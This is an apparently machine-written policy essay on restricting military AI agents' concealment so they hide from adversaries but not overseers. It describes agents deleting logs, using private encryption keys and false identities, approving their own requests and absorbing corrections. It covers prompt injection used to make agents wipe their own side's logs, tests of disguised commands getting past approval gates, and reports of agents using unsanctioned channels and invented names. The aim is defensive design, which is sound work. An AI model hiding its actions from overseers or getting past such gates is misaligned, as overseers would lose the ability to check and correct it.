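# Limiting an AI agent's permission to conceal, so that it can hide from adversaries but not from its own overseers

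## Why an agent that hides from an enemy could also hide from its commanders

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as a command line, a network connection or a messaging account. War on the Rocks' *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* describes an agent as a model wrapped in "tools, memory, planning loops". Armed forces want such agents partly for work that depends on secrecy, but the methods that hide an agent's actions from an enemy can also hide them from its own commanders.

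Military secrecy takes two main forms. Operations security denies an adversary the signs from which it could infer plans and capabilities. Military deception misleads adversary decision makers so that they act, or fail to act, in ways that help the deceiver. Before the Normandy landings of 1944, the Allies kept the date and the beaches secret, and they also invented an army group in south-east England to persuade German commanders that the attack would come near Calais. Concealment covers both, since it means any act that keeps an observer from learning the truth, whether by hiding something or by showing something false. Much of it today relies on cover infrastructure, which consists of the false identities, front organisations, accounts, domains and relay servers that hide who is behind an operation.

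An overseer is any person or body entitled to know what the agent did, such as its commander, an inspector general or a legislative committee. Overseers seldom watch an operation directly, so they depend on oversight channels, which include logs, reports, monitors, inspections and independent sensors. A human officer is also an oversight channel, because he can be questioned under oath and may refuse or report an order. With an agent, overseers know little beyond what the other channels show them.

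Older military machines posed less of a problem. Sahoo (2026) points out in *The Controllability Trap* that a drone that flies from waypoint to waypoint cannot misinterpret an instruction. But an agent reads a goal in ordinary language and makes its own plan. The commander grants it a general permission to conceal, without listing each act in advance, and the agent chooses the specific acts.

### Three ordinary acts, each with two audiences

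Suppose an agent has entered an enemy supply network with orders to stay unnoticed. To follow those orders, it deletes the computers' records of who logged in, which programs ran and which files changed. The network's defenders can no longer use those records to detect or reconstruct the intrusion. An inspector also can't use them a month later to check whether the agent kept to the military depot on its target list or passed through a hospital on the same network. On a machine that the enemy owns, the deleted records may have been the only account of the agent's conduct that the agent did not write itself.

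Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the key can read it. An enemy who taps the line learns that data passed, roughly how much and when. A security officer monitoring the agent from its own side learns only the same things unless he has a key. An agent that can make its own keys could therefore exchange messages with other machines without any human on either side being able to read them.

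A false identity can also hide an agent from both the enemy and its own side. If the agent writes to an enemy procurement officer as the sales manager of an invented trading firm, the officer cannot connect the letters with an army. An auditor from the agent's own side who checks the mail provider's records finds the same sales manager, and has no reason to look further unless someone has kept a list linking the invented name to the agent. Where the rules require a second human to approve a request, an agent with convincing human identities might also use one of them to approve its own request.

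In all three cases, the overseer differs from the enemy only in holding a copy of the log made before the deletion, a key, or a register of false names. Without these, the agent could still be trained to conceal things only from the enemy. That would help, but the protection would then depend on the agent's judgement about who it is dealing with. The agent has to judge from accounts and network addresses, and an inspector who tests an operation unannounced looks much like an intruder.

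### Three ways the permission can fail

An agent may deliberately use its permission to conceal against its overseers, even if it bears them no ill will. If training rewarded the agent for finishing missions, and it expects a review to halt the current one, it has a reason to keep the reviewer ignorant, and the permission has already given it the tools. Sahoo describes a milder, related behaviour called "correction absorption", in which an agent formally accepts an order and then plans around it. In a hypothetical scenario, a commander tells eight surveillance drones watching a river crossing to disregard a false target. One drone acknowledges the order but moves only 40 per cent of its sensor time away from the target area. Sahoo made up the figures to illustrate a framework, so they are not evidence of how often this happens, but the example shows that a commander who reads only the acknowledgement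 will wrongly believe the drone has fully complied.

An intruder may also steer an otherwise obedient agent into hiding things from its own side. Sahoo lists planted intelligence, spoofed sensors and indirect prompt injection, which means instructions hidden in material the agent reads. The command remains authentic, but the agent misinterprets it. An enemy can therefore get the Army's logs wiped without forging an order, by persuading the agent that the server holding them belongs to the enemy. A genuine order would then seem to cover wiping them. An Army official described the wider danger to companies at an industry event, saying "if the adversaries attack our agents, now we're exposed", DefenseScoop reported.

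An agent can also mislead its overseers by accident, because they often get information from the same systems as the enemy. Suppose an agent fills part of an army's network with fake machines and activity to mislead an intruder. These decoys will also appear on the sensors that the army's analysts use to monitor the network. If nobody has told the analysts about the decoys, they will count the fake machines in their inventories and report the fake activity up the chain of command as real.

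These failures need different remedies. Better training might make an agent less inclined to deceive its commanders, but it would help less against an enemy who feeds the agent false facts, and it would not help an analyst who has mistaken a decoy for a server. A log that the agent cannot access would stay intact in all three cases, though the analyst would still need to know which machines in it are decoys.

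### Uber's Greyball

Human organisations have had the same problem. *How Uber Deceives the Authorities Worldwide*, by Mike Isaac in *The New York Times* (March 2017), used interviews and documents from four current and former Uber employees to describe Greyball, a tool the ride-hailing company had built. Uber said Greyball began as a way to scramble the positions of cars on the screen so that competitors could not find its drivers, whom taxi workers in several countries were attacking. Uber made it part of a wider programme against people who violated its terms of service. When someone opened the app from a marked account, it showed fake cars or none.

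Uber was meanwhile moving into cities that had not authorised its service, where inspectors posed as passengers to collect evidence. Uber's staff looked for signs that a user was an official, such as frequent use of the app near government offices or a payment card tied to a police credit union, and marked those accounts too. In late 2014, inspector Erich England tried to hail a car in a sting operation in Portland, Oregon. Some of the cars on the screen were fictitious, and the drivers who accepted soon cancelled. Uber's legal team had approved the programme. After the article appeared, Uber first defended Greyball as protection against competitors, people who meant to harm drivers, and opponents working with officials. Within a week it announced that it would prohibit using the tool against local regulators.

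Uber could use the same tool against city inspectors as against hostile taxi drivers. It had defined its targets by their behaviour, and an inspector who opened an account under false pretences broke the terms of service, just as a robber did. The inspectors were also using Uber's own app to learn about its operations, so the company controlled their source of information.

Managers chose to use Greyball this way, so the case is not evidence of how often an AI agent would do the same. But the people who run a concealing system may themselves want to hide information from an inspector, and an agent that obeyed them perfectly would help them do it. Greyball became public because employees knew about it and talked. If an agent ran such a scheme with little human help, fewer people would know enough to expose it.

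### How near the need is

The US Army supplies some of the clearest public evidence that armed forces want agents of this kind. Army Cyber Command, which defends the Army's networks and attacks those of adversaries, set up Task Force Lexington in April 2026 to build agents for jobs that its human specialists do. About ten people train the agents. According to TechRadar's *US Army’s AI agents are learning real cyber jobs*, an agent must pass a job qualification before it works on missions under human supervision. SC Media's *Army establishes new task force to explore AI in cyber command* reports that 17 agent-run elements scan the Defense Department's network each day.

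Humans still review this work. Lt. Gen. Christopher Eubank, who heads the command, said on 12 October 2026 that every machine team checks in with its human team daily (MeriTalk, *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks*, 2026). A governance board decides which tasks an agent may go on to do unsupervised (Ceder, *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium*, 2026). According to The Vanguard USA, Eubank also said that none of the agents "have strayed to this point" and asked how to "incrementally reduce the guardrails over time". His assurance that none have strayed covers a few months of work by agents that began in a sandbox, a closed test environment, and are so far allowed to do little on their own.

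The agents' speed makes the daily check difficult. Eubank said an agent could finish in two days what had taken an analytics support officer six months. At that rate, one daily check has to cover about three months of an officer's work. No reviewer can redo that much, so reviewers must rely on records and samples, and an agent able to alter the records could defeat the check without deceiving anyone in conversation.

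The Army also plans to use agents to deceive attackers. AFCEA's *The Army Seeks Solutions To Respond Agentically to Cyber Threats* quotes Brandon Pugh, the principal cyber adviser to the Army secretary, asking an industry audience in August 2026, "how are we leveraging agentic deception agents?" In October he described an "agentic deception" effort to lure attackers away from the Army's "crown jewels" and make them use up their tokens elsewhere. Tokens are the units of text in which AI companies measure usage of their models, so Pugh evidently expects many of the attackers to be AI agents too. The Vanguard USA reported that he gave no date for a call for bids. Given their purpose, the decoys seem likely to sit inside the Army's own network. If they do, the first problem to expect is that they accidentally deceive the Army's own analysts.

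A sister project, Griffin, which is meant to produce agents that respond to intrusions, is further along. In October the Army chose Amazon Web Services and World Wide Technology for pilot work worth a combined $2.6 million, according to ExecutiveGov's *Army Taps AWS, WWT for Project Griffin, AI Cyber Pilot*. DefenseScoop reported that the Army's call for bids required a "complete and automated audit trail" of every action the system takes. This requirement is a useful precedent for the deception project, although the trail's value depends on who holds it and whether the agent can change it.

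Plans for offensive agents go much further towards concealment. In October 2026 Sam Biddle of The Intercept revealed documents that the Army had circulated to potential contractors for a programme codenamed ECHOTRIBBLE. As summarised in Help Net Security's *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks* (2026), the Army wants agents that enter an adversary's network, find and disable a target, copy themselves onto nearby devices and then destroy themselves, ideally before the victim notices. The agents should hide any necessary transmissions and report back to the Army as little as possible. According to the project's public page, the agent "must operate with minimal human oversight".

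Almost every item on that list also removes a way for overseers to monitor the agent. An agent that destroys itself destroys its working notes, hidden transmissions are harder for friendly monitors to read, and infrequent reports leave commanders with little other information. Neither Help Net Security nor Tom's Hardware's *US Army reportedly developing program that would deploy AI agents* mentions any requirement that a record reach overseers another way, though the Army may have set one in documents that reporters have not seen. Tom's Hardware reported that the Army narrowed 65 proposals to five, and KultureGeek's *ECHOTRIBBLE*, relaying Gizmodo, adds that it picked one candidate on 8 October for a future contract. Nothing public indicates that a working tool exists.

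Advanced commercial models are moving onto networks that few outsiders can inspect. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle to deploy their AI on its classified networks "for lawful operational use", according to DefenseScoop's *DOD expands classified AI work with 8 companies excluding Anthropic* (2026). The agreements cover networks at Impact Level 6, which handle secret data, and at Impact Level 7, a semi-official category, though some of the companies were still settling details (Breaking Defense, 2026). If someone has these models conceal things, the overseers will be a small group with clearances, and outside researchers and journalists are unlikely to notice a gap in the record. Officials gave little information about how they would use the systems, Financial Express noted, so the agreements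 don't prove that anyone plans such concealment.

Military evidence is lacking on whether agents would hide things from the people in charge of them, but two findings from August 2026 about other AI agents are relevant. METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* after agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an OpenAI test of their hacking skill. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had supposedly isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR judged that the agents attacked mainly to find out how the test's scoring worked. That month, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, also reported on agents that used false identities.

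Nobody had told the agents in either case to conceal anything. They began using an unauthorised channel and invented names while doing other work. Neither finding establishes that an agent would deliberately hide from its commanders, and test conditions differ from a military network. But an army that trains and equips an agent to conceal, and rewards it for succeeding, would be starting with a model that may already do some of this without being asked.

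### The designs in outline

Any limit starts from a concealment permission, a written and enforced statement of what an agent may conceal, from whom, by what means and for how long. American doctrine already forbids commanders to aim deception at their own government. Four designs are meant to hold the agent to its permission, though each hinders the mission somewhat. Separation of duties divides a sensitive operation so that no single party can propose, approve, carry out and audit it. An audit exemption is a fixed limit built into a concealment tool so that the tool leaves the overseers' records and sensors untouched. Out-of-band telemetry automatically records the agent's actions and sends the record by a path the agent can neither read nor write. Parties other than the agent and its operators then hold the record in escrow and may open it only under stated conditions. Under human custody,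 human custodians keep the false identities, accounts and relay servers, lend them to the agent under rules, and can take them back.

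## Writing the permission: who may be deceived, and who never

Armies already write such permissions for human deceivers. *JP 3-13.4*, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's 2017 doctrine for operations combining the American services, defines military deception by its target, "adversary military, paramilitary, or violent extremist organization decision makers". Planners must identify who has the authority to make the decision they want and state what that person should do as a result. Deception in support of operations security is a looser category, which aims to confuse foreign intelligence services without seeking a particular decision.

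The US Army's *Army Support to Military Deception* (FM 3-13.4, 2019) adds that neither a deception nor the planning for it may target, mislead or try to influence the US government, Congress, the American public or the American news media. Lawyers review every deception to "eliminate, minimize, or mitigate" the possibility that it will do so, wording that leaves room for some unintended effects. Officers need further legal review before they deliberately target anyone else outside the enemy's military decision-making. Misusing the Red Cross emblem and pretending to surrender in order to attack are among the methods that are unlawful even against an enemy commander.

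A commander cannot approve his own deception plan. The commander two levels up must approve it, so a brigade's plan goes past its division to the corps. Larger joint deceptions follow separate instructions. Outsiders cannot read the full approval rules because one of those instructions is classified, as the Federation of American Scientists noted. Planners work apart from the rest of the staff, in what the Joint Chiefs of Staff call an "access-controlled, parallel planning process", and only a few people see the whole plan. Each deceptive event gets its own number in a schedule that records what will happen, when and where, and who controls it. A termination plan names the first commander who may call the deception off.

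The U.S. Marine Corps' *Deception* (2024) appears to be the newest public American manual on the subject. It extends the protected list to international media, "US decision makers" and public opinion, and it requires a communication officer to review every deception operation. Its guiding orders date from 2015 to 2021 (U.S. Marine Corps, *Availability of Marine Corps Tactical Publication (MCTP) 3-32F, Deception*, 2024), well before the Army set up its task force for cyber agents. All these rules bind human officers, and no armed force appears to have published an equivalent for an AI agent.

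### From a manual to a rule that software can check

A trained officer who reads "adversary decision makers" knows roughly whom the phrase covers and asks a lawyer about unclear cases. Software needs the same permission split into fields it can compare with a proposed action. The table lists nine of these fields, with invented entries for an agent that runs decoy servers on its own army's network.

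| Field | What it settles | Example entry |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Which agent, running which version of a model, holds the permission | Agent D-4, model version 12 |
| Permitted act | What kind of concealment it may carry out | Run fake servers and generate traffic between them |
| Target audience | Whom it may mislead, and who else will see the deception | Intruders; the network's defenders will also see it |
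| Facts hidden | What it may keep the target from knowing | That 40 registered servers are fake |
| Means | Which tools it may use, and which methods it may never use | One decoy tool; no log deletion, no medical names or emblems |
| Place | Which networks, addresses or regions the permission covers | Two address ranges on a logistics network |
| Expiry | When the permission lapses, and who can end it sooner | 30 days; the head of network defence can stop it at once |
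| Approver | Who signed it | A commander two levels up, after legal review |
| Record required | What overseers must hold before and after each act | A register entry before launch, then a full activity log |

A policy gate is software outside the agent that allows, refuses or refers each action. It permits an action only if every field matches, and it should refuse if a field is blank. The gate can verify the agent's credential, the network address, the time and the approver's digital signature without understanding the operation.

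The target audience is harder to check, because a network address doesn't show who reads the messages sent to it. Someone has to replace "enemy procurement officer" with a list of accounts that an intelligence officer has traced to him, and set a date to recheck them, since an account's user can change. When the gate cannot match a recipient to an account on the list, it should refer the message to a human.

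The field for hidden facts limits the agent to hiding only the facts listed there. If the field lists only the fact that a server is fake, the agent may not hide that it copied a file from a real server. Without the field, the agent could treat any awkward fact about the operation as part of the secret.

### Why the rule should list targets

A drafter can either list the permitted targets and have the gate refuse deception of anyone else, or list the protected overseers and have the gate allow deception of anyone else. If the lists were complete and accurate, both rules would protect every overseer. But real lists have gaps, and an overseer missing from the list is protected only if it is a list of permitted targets.

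Suppose the protected list contains the commander, the inspector general and two legislative committees. The legislature then appoints a special commission, and its investigator asks the agent for its files. Nobody has added him to the list, so the agent may lawfully give him false ones. If the list instead named permitted targets, the gate would block the deception, because nobody has named the investigator as an enemy.

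If a rule lists the people an agent must not deceive, the agent may deceive any overseer who was left off the list by mistake. If the rule instead lists the only people the agent may deceive, the agent may deceive an overseer only if someone wrongly lists him as a target.

The American manuals show how easily lists of protected groups can differ. The joint publication's central ban covers Congress, the public and the news media, while the publication mentions the US government only in a separate sentence about public affairs work. The Army manual includes the government in the ban itself. An officer who knew only the joint version would probably not conclude that he could deceive an inspector general in his own department, because the definition of deception already limits its targets to adversaries. But a gate given only the joint list would let an agent deceive that inspector general.

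Listing targets can delay the mission. If the enemy starts using a new relay server at night, the agent cannot deceive the server's operators until an officer adds them to the list. But that failure appears at once as a refusal in the log, so someone can correct it, whereas an overseer whom the agent has deceived doesn't know there is anything to correct. Firewalls commonly take the same approach as the list, blocking any network traffic that no rule allows.

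A list of targets can still cover the wrong people if it describes behaviour instead of naming parties, as Uber's did with Greyball. An entry such as "anyone who probes this network" would include an inspector running an unannounced test. Officers should name targets where they can, and a list of protected parties should override the target list in case somebody makes a mistake. With decoy servers, the army can't name the targets because it doesn't know in advance who will break in. Everyone on the network sees the same decoys, so overseers can be protected only by giving them extra information.

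### The two-view condition

Most deceptions have this problem to some degree. Friend and foe alike can observe virtually every military action in modern combat, according to a Breaking Defense (2023) article on the Army's information doctrine. The U.S. Army manual includes "foreign and domestic news media" among the conduits through which information reaches an enemy commander, although American news media are on its protected list. The joint publication lists contracts for services or supplies as a means of deception. If planners placed a false order to suggest that troops were moving, an auditor of military contracts could read the same paperwork as the enemy.

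The permission therefore needs a condition on what each side can see. Let *s* be the true state of affairs and *c* the state that the cover story describes. Let *A*(*x*) be everything the adversary can observe when the state is *x*, and *O*(*x*) everything a given overseer can observe. The condition is:

*A*(*s*) = *A*(*c*) and *O*(*s*) ≠ *O*(*c*)

The truth and the cover story must look the same to the adversary and different to the overseer. An exact match is rare because decoys have small flaws and sensors make errors, so a workable rule sets two tolerances. For any test the adversary runs, the probability that it reports a deception should differ by at most a small ε between the true state and the cover story. The overseer's test should give the right answer with probability at least 1 − δ. The commander can choose ε, based on how much risk of discovery is acceptable for the mission,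 but the overseers should set δ because they suffer the consequences of a wrong answer.

If an overseer has only the adversary's information, *O* depends only on *A*. When *A*(*s*) equals *A*(*c*), *O*(*s*) also equals *O*(*c*), and the deception fools the overseer too, however loyal the agent is. He therefore needs a key, a register or a log of his own.

An overseer who knows that the cover story is false may still not know what actually happened. The agent might run 40 decoys as permitted, or it might also use one of them to store files copied from a hospital. A register would list the same 40 fake servers in both cases, so the overseer could not use it to tell which had happened. The condition should therefore require that whenever two possible situations differ in a fact an overseer is entitled to know, what the overseer sees differs too. For the decoys, that requires a record of what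 each one did as well as a list of where they are.

Overseers also need the truth at different times. A commander and the people defending a network act within minutes on what they see, so they must be able to tell the truth from the cover story immediately. An inspector general or a legislative committee can often wait months, so the two may look the same to them at first, provided they can tell them apart by a fixed deadline. A record of what the agent did must exist from the moment of the act and stay out of the agent's reach until that deadline, or the agent could edit it to match the cover story.

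Existing termination plans come close to this, because they specify when to release information about a deception. But the Army manual also allows such a plan to include a cover story in case anyone asks about deception's role in an operation. An agent's permission should state that it may never answer an overseer's question with the cover story. If the overseer isn't cleared to hear the answer, the agent should openly refuse to give it and refer the overseer to someone who can.

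### Decoy servers on the army's own network

The joint and Army manuals both describe using false servers, with imitation traffic and stored data, to protect a military network. Suppose a logistics network has 600 real servers and the permission in the table allows an agent to add 40 decoys. An intruder who scans the network finds 640 machines with similar names, software and update times. He has to search them one by one for the shipping schedules he wants, and some of the schedules he finds are false.

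If nobody has told the army's own defenders about the decoys, they also count 640 servers. When the intruder copies a false schedule, an analyst may report that the enemy knows the route of a real convoy, and the commander could then reroute the convoy for no reason. The agent has followed its orders exactly, but *O*(*s*) equals *O*(*c*) for the analyst.

A register held by the defenders fixes most of this. To launch a decoy, the agent sends the gate a request with the proposed address. The decoy starts only after the gate has checked the nine fields and written the address into the register. If the decoy started first, a crash before the entry was written would leave a fake server that nobody knew about. The agent can request entries but cannot change or remove them.

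The network's sensors send a copy of the traffic to an analysis system on a separate network. Software there compares the addresses with the register and labels the 40 decoys, so the labels never cross the network that the intruder can read. This gives the defenders accurate counts and a good alarm. No clerk has a reason to open a decoy, so anyone who does is probably an intruder, a lost employee or an inspector.

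The defenders can then check the agent by comparing the number of servers the sensors detect with the number in the inventory of real machines plus the number in the register, which here should be 600 + 40 = 640. If the sensors detect 641, somebody has connected an unlisted machine or the agent has started a decoy without permission. The check works only if the agent cannot alter any of the three figures. It also misses the hospital files stored on a registered decoy, so the permission requires an activity log too.

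One leak of the register would expose all 40 decoys, so doctrine would restrict it to people who need to know, but a network may have dozens of analysts working in shifts. The Army manual offers a partial answer, because it provides for different levels of access and tells deception officers to isolate the false information their work generates. The army could give the register to shift leaders and the small team that checks reports before they reach the commander. The other analysts would work from unlabelled traffic, and the checking team would remove the decoys from their findings.

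The permission should openly list those analysts as overseers who would be deceived for a few hours, with a deadline for telling them the truth before their reports leave the team. They also need someone to call before doing anything hard to reverse, such as shutting down a supply system because an intruder seems to have entered it. Even then, some of them will waste time investigating fake servers.

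Defenders who know about the decoys can give them away by how they act. If technicians install security updates on 600 real servers and ignore 40 decoys, an intruder who watches long enough can tell them apart. Technicians therefore have to maintain the decoys as if they were real.

### Allies, neutral parties and commercial platforms

Allies are not enemies, and most are not overseers with a right to the whole record. A list of permitted targets excludes allies by default, but a false unit on a shared map could still lead an allied commander to count on help that doesn't exist. American doctrine has a foreign disclosure officer help decide what partners may learn about a deception. An agent's permission should record that decision for each ally whose systems the deception will reach. If the army won't inform an ally, it should keep the deception off the system they share. Telling one liaison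 officer may be enough, and each additional person told raises the risk of a leak.

An agent can harm neutral parties by impersonating them as well as by deceiving them. An enemy commander may be a lawful target, but an agent that writes to him as a hospital administrator puts real hospitals at risk, because the enemy may stop trusting them. The Army manual lists feigning non-hostile relations to gain a military advantage among prohibited methods. According to the manual, the line between lawful and unlawful ruses is sometimes unclear. The gate should refuse all requests to pose as a protected identity and send requests to pose as a civilian to a lawyer, because these cases are difficult even for lawyers and an agent cannot settle them in seconds.

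Commercial platforms mix all these audiences. Military.com's *After a Decade, the Marine Corps Releases New Deception Doctrine* recounts a Reuters investigation of a secret Pentagon campaign that used fake social media accounts to discredit Chinese vaccines in the Philippines during the COVID-19 pandemic. A Defense Department spokesperson did not deny the campaign. Reuters found no evidence that the Pentagon had run it in the United States. But the people it misled included the public of an American ally, and the platform's staff also saw the fake users.

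A permission to deceive only adversary military decision makers would not have covered that campaign. But armed forces also conduct influence operations aimed at foreign civilians, under separate rules, and the same false account can serve either purpose. So a human, not the agent, has to decide which rules apply before the agent starts. Whoever writes the permission should also assume that Americans and journalists will see anything the agent posts on a public platform, whatever audience it selects.

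The company that developed the model is another awkward case. It may need to know if the model evades controls, since other customers use related versions, but it has no general right to learn where an army is operating. On a classified network, it may see nothing unless the army reports to it. A reasonable permission would treat the developer as an overseer of the model's conduct only. The army could hide targets and locations from the developer, but the agent could not hide an attempt to disable monitoring. Cleared staff would report any such attempt to the developer without the operational details.

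### What the developers' own rules add

Developers also train their models to follow published rules of conduct. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, released in January 2026, says Claude should basically never lie to or actively deceive anyone it interacts with, including people who give it no instructions, such as the other side in a negotiation. It also gives very high priority to not undermining legitimate human oversight, so Claude should not deceive those it works for, evade monitoring or behave differently when it thinks nobody is watching.

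These honesty rules govern Claude's own sincere statements, and Anthropic uses potential harm to judge other tasks that involve deception. Setting up a decoy server might therefore be acceptable, but writing to an enemy officer as the sales manager of an invented firm would be much harder to reconcile with Anthropic's constitution. The constitution covers the company's general-access models, and the company says some specialised models don't fully fit it.

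The December 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions by authority, with OpenAI's rules first, then those of businesses that build on its models, then users' requests. Its honesty rule centres on the user, whom the model should by default not mislead. OpenAI also forbids the model to pursue goals of its own, such as self-preservation, avoiding shutdown or accumulating resources. This prohibition is relevant to an agent that might hide from a reviewer to keep a mission going.

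Neither company wrote its rules to permit military deception, and the two sets of rules have different implications for an army. A model that refuses to deceive anyone is of little use for operating under false identities. If the army retrains it to deceive enemies, the retraining may also make it less honest with overseers, and the army could learn little about the altered model from the original developer's assurances.

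Trained norms can still help in cases a written rule doesn't cover. The gate checks only the address and the signature, so it can confirm that an account is on the list of targets but can't tell that the person answering is a nurse. An agent that understands the conversation may notice this, and can then stop and ask. It might also question a properly signed order that would keep information from an inspector.

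But overseers cannot inspect a norm, and agents have broken instructions that existed only in their prompts. An honest agent can also still be misled by an enemy who feeds it false information. The army should therefore let the agent use its judgement to narrow the permission, by refusing or asking about an act that the gate would allow, but never to widen it.

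## Separation of duties: who proposes, approves, carries out and audits

A limited permission to conceal restrains an agent only if someone else decides whether each act falls within it. Accountants have long applied the same principle to money by having different clerks order goods, confirm that they arrived and pay the bill. A clerk who handled all three steps could invent a supplier and pay himself, but he would need accomplices if the steps were divided.

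David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney turned the principle into rules for computers in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987). They argued that military rules mainly kept secrets from people without clearance, whereas businesses worried more about fraud and error. In their model, users can change important data only by running certified procedures on it, and the system keeps a list of which user may run which procedure on which data. Someone must certify that this list separates duties properly, and nobody may run a procedure that they have the power to certify. Each procedure also logs enough information to reconstruct what it did, and users can add to the log but not change existing entries.

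That October the National Computer Security Center, part of the US Defense Department, co-sponsored a workshop in response to the paper, according to NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*. An agent that conceals things for an army needs both kinds of security, because it has to keep secrets from the enemy and leave its overseers a record they can trust.

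*Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53), the main catalogue of safeguards from the US standards agency NIST, lists separation of duties as control AC-5. It tells organisations to document which duties need separating and to set access rights accordingly. The people who administer access must not also administer audits. The catalogue says the control reduces the risk of abuse "without collusion", so it may offer little protection if the parties cooperate. A related control, dual authorisation, requires two people to approve a sensitive command. NIST suggests rotating the approvers to make collusion less likely, and tells organisations to weigh the risk of delay where safety depends on an immediate response.

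### One request, four roles

Suppose the agent inside the enemy supply network wants to delete the traces its last login left on a server. It submits a typed request, which is a form whose fields accept only certain kinds of value. The form names the operation, the server, the log file, the exact lines to delete and the permission the agent is relying on. The agent has to pick the operation from a fixed list. If it could write an ordinary command instead, the gate would have to recognise each of the many ways to write the same command.

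The policy gate compares the form with the permission's fields and checks that the overseers already hold a copy of the lines. It could then approve the request itself, but this server also handles a hospital's orders, so the gate refers the request to an officer. If he doesn't answer within the time limit, the gate rejects the request.

A separate program, the executor, carries out the deletion. It holds the passwords and the deletion tool, which the agent cannot use. The executor has to check the approval itself, because the agent might alter any software it controls. *ContextNest* (2026), a design for managing the documents that AI agents rely on, takes a similar approach. It forbids people to approve documents they wrote. It enforces this rule where the system changes a document's status, not on the user's screen, so a tampered program on the user's side cannot skip the check.

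Later an auditor compares the approvals with the executor's reports and with independent evidence, such as traffic records. He looks for deletions that nobody approved and requests that the approver should have refused. He needs to answer to someone outside the operation, such as an inspector general, because the commander who ordered it may not want to hear about mistakes. The auditor is needed even when the gates are good. *Authority-Inference Separation in Agentic Finance* (2026) proposes a comparable gate for agents that handle payments and describes it as a first line of control that does not replace internal audit.

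### Why an approval must fit the exact content and work only once

Suppose the officer approves a program that deletes 30 lines from the log on the enemy's server. If the approval contains only a request number, the agent can rewrite the program afterwards to delete a log on its own army's server. To prevent this, the gate calculates a hash of the program, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one character, and includes it in the approval. The executor calculates the hash again just before running the program and refuses to run it if the hashes differ.

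Even an unchanged program can do something the officer didn't expect. A program that deletes "the last 30 lines" will delete different lines if it runs an hour later, and one that downloads instructions as it runs could do almost anything. The program should therefore identify the exact lines to delete and contain everything it needs.

The approval should also stop working after one use. Suppose an agent has approval to start a decoy server at one address, and the defenders later shut the decoy down and remove it from their register. If the approval still works, the agent can start the decoy again and the defenders won't know that it is fake. The executor should mark the approval as used before it acts. If the executor then crashes, the agent only has to ask for a new approval.

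An agent that cannot contact its base is harder to control this way. The army could give it a fixed number of single-use approvals before it leaves, but nobody would yet know which log lines it would need to delete, so the approvals could specify only a tool and some limits on its use. The executor would also have to travel with the agent and run on an enemy computer.

### Jing's test of the four roles

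Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, built a system with all four roles and attacked it. It sits between an agent and the computer's operating system. Its gate applies fixed rules and uses no AI model, so it gives the same answer to the same request whichever model sends it. The paper is a preprint by a single independent researcher, who ran the experiments on one Windows computer.

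Jing wrote 313 test cases. In 54, the agent is given ordinary tasks that it should be able to do. Another 74 are openly dangerous operations, and 122 are attempts to get past the rules by disguising a dangerous command, for example by writing a protected file's name in an unusual form. In 31 cases, a request is tampered with after approval or an approval is misused. The remaining 32 break part of the system to see whether it refuses requests, as it should.

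Jing compared eight variants, from no controls to the complete system, mainly by the share of disguised attacks each let through. Five of the 122 attacks could not have run on any variant, so the figures below cover the other 117. They include five of the eight variants.

| Variant | Disguised attacks let through |
|---|---|
| No controls | 98.3% |
| A gate that checks the text of commands | 43.6% |
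| All four roles | 30.8% |
| All four roles, with a check that the file has not changed since approval | 30.8% |
| The same, with an operating-system sandbox | 7.7% |

The sandbox confines a program to certain folders, whatever the gate has approved. It stopped 27 of the 36 attacks that got past the four roles. An army should not expect the same benefit when limiting concealment, because a sandbox controls where a program can write but does not control who reads the result. An agent could send an inspector a false message without touching any forbidden folder.

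The 7.7% also comes from a simulation of the sandbox. When Jing ran attacks against the real one, 5 of the 66 that tested it took effect, or 7.6%. The simulation had also predicted five successes, but for five different attacks, so the similar rates are weak evidence that the simulation is accurate. One real attack deleted a file outside the agent's folder because the sandbox restricted deletions on only one drive. Still, of the 88 attacks Jing ran both with and without the sandbox, 45 succeeded only without it.

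The complete system refused 6 of the 54 ordinary tasks (11.1%). The simulation had refused 11, but 5 of those only read files, which the real sandbox allows. The gate itself refused none. The sandbox blocked the 6 because its list of permitted folders differed from the gate's. An army could have the same trouble if its gate and its concealment tool had different versions of the target list.

Jing also tested whether an instruction would be enough without a gate. Claude Opus 5, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6 Astra were each told to require explicit approval before any dangerous action, and then judged 150 of the cases five times. They let through 89.8%, 94.9% and 100% of the disguised attacks respectively. These rates overstate the models' failures, because Jing counted a request for confirmation as permission, assuming that an agent working alone would grant its own request. The comparison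 with the system is also rough, because the models were tested on a smaller sample. Repeated runs of the same case agreed only 48.7% to 71.3% of the time, even at the setting meant to make answers most repeatable.

The system recorded every step when requests arrived one at a time. When two programs wrote to the log at once, 9.66% of the records disappeared without warning. The loss rose to 21.93% with four programs and 31.32% with eight. Jing fixed this by making the programs take turns writing, which made each write take about 4.5 times as long. Before the fix, an auditor could have read the whole log of a busy system and missed nearly a third of what happened, even though nobody had tampered with it.

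The lost records were one of four defects that Jing found by testing, after design reviews had missed them all. A programming error made the system refuse every request of two types, which looked like strictness rather than a fault. In an early version, the approval covered only the description of a request, so an agent could swap the file afterwards, and two of seven such attacks deleted a test file. Checking the file just before running it raised the share of attacks blocked after approval from 61.3% to 90.3%. Approvals also remained valid after use, and the system blocked only 77.8% of attempts to reuse them. Making approvals single-use raised that to 100%.

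Jing assumed that the attacker could not alter the gate, its rules or the log, and left out collusion between agents. The results are good evidence for keeping approval outside the model. But none of the tasks involved concealment, so the results don't show that a gate would recognise an improper deception.

### Agents that approve one another's requests

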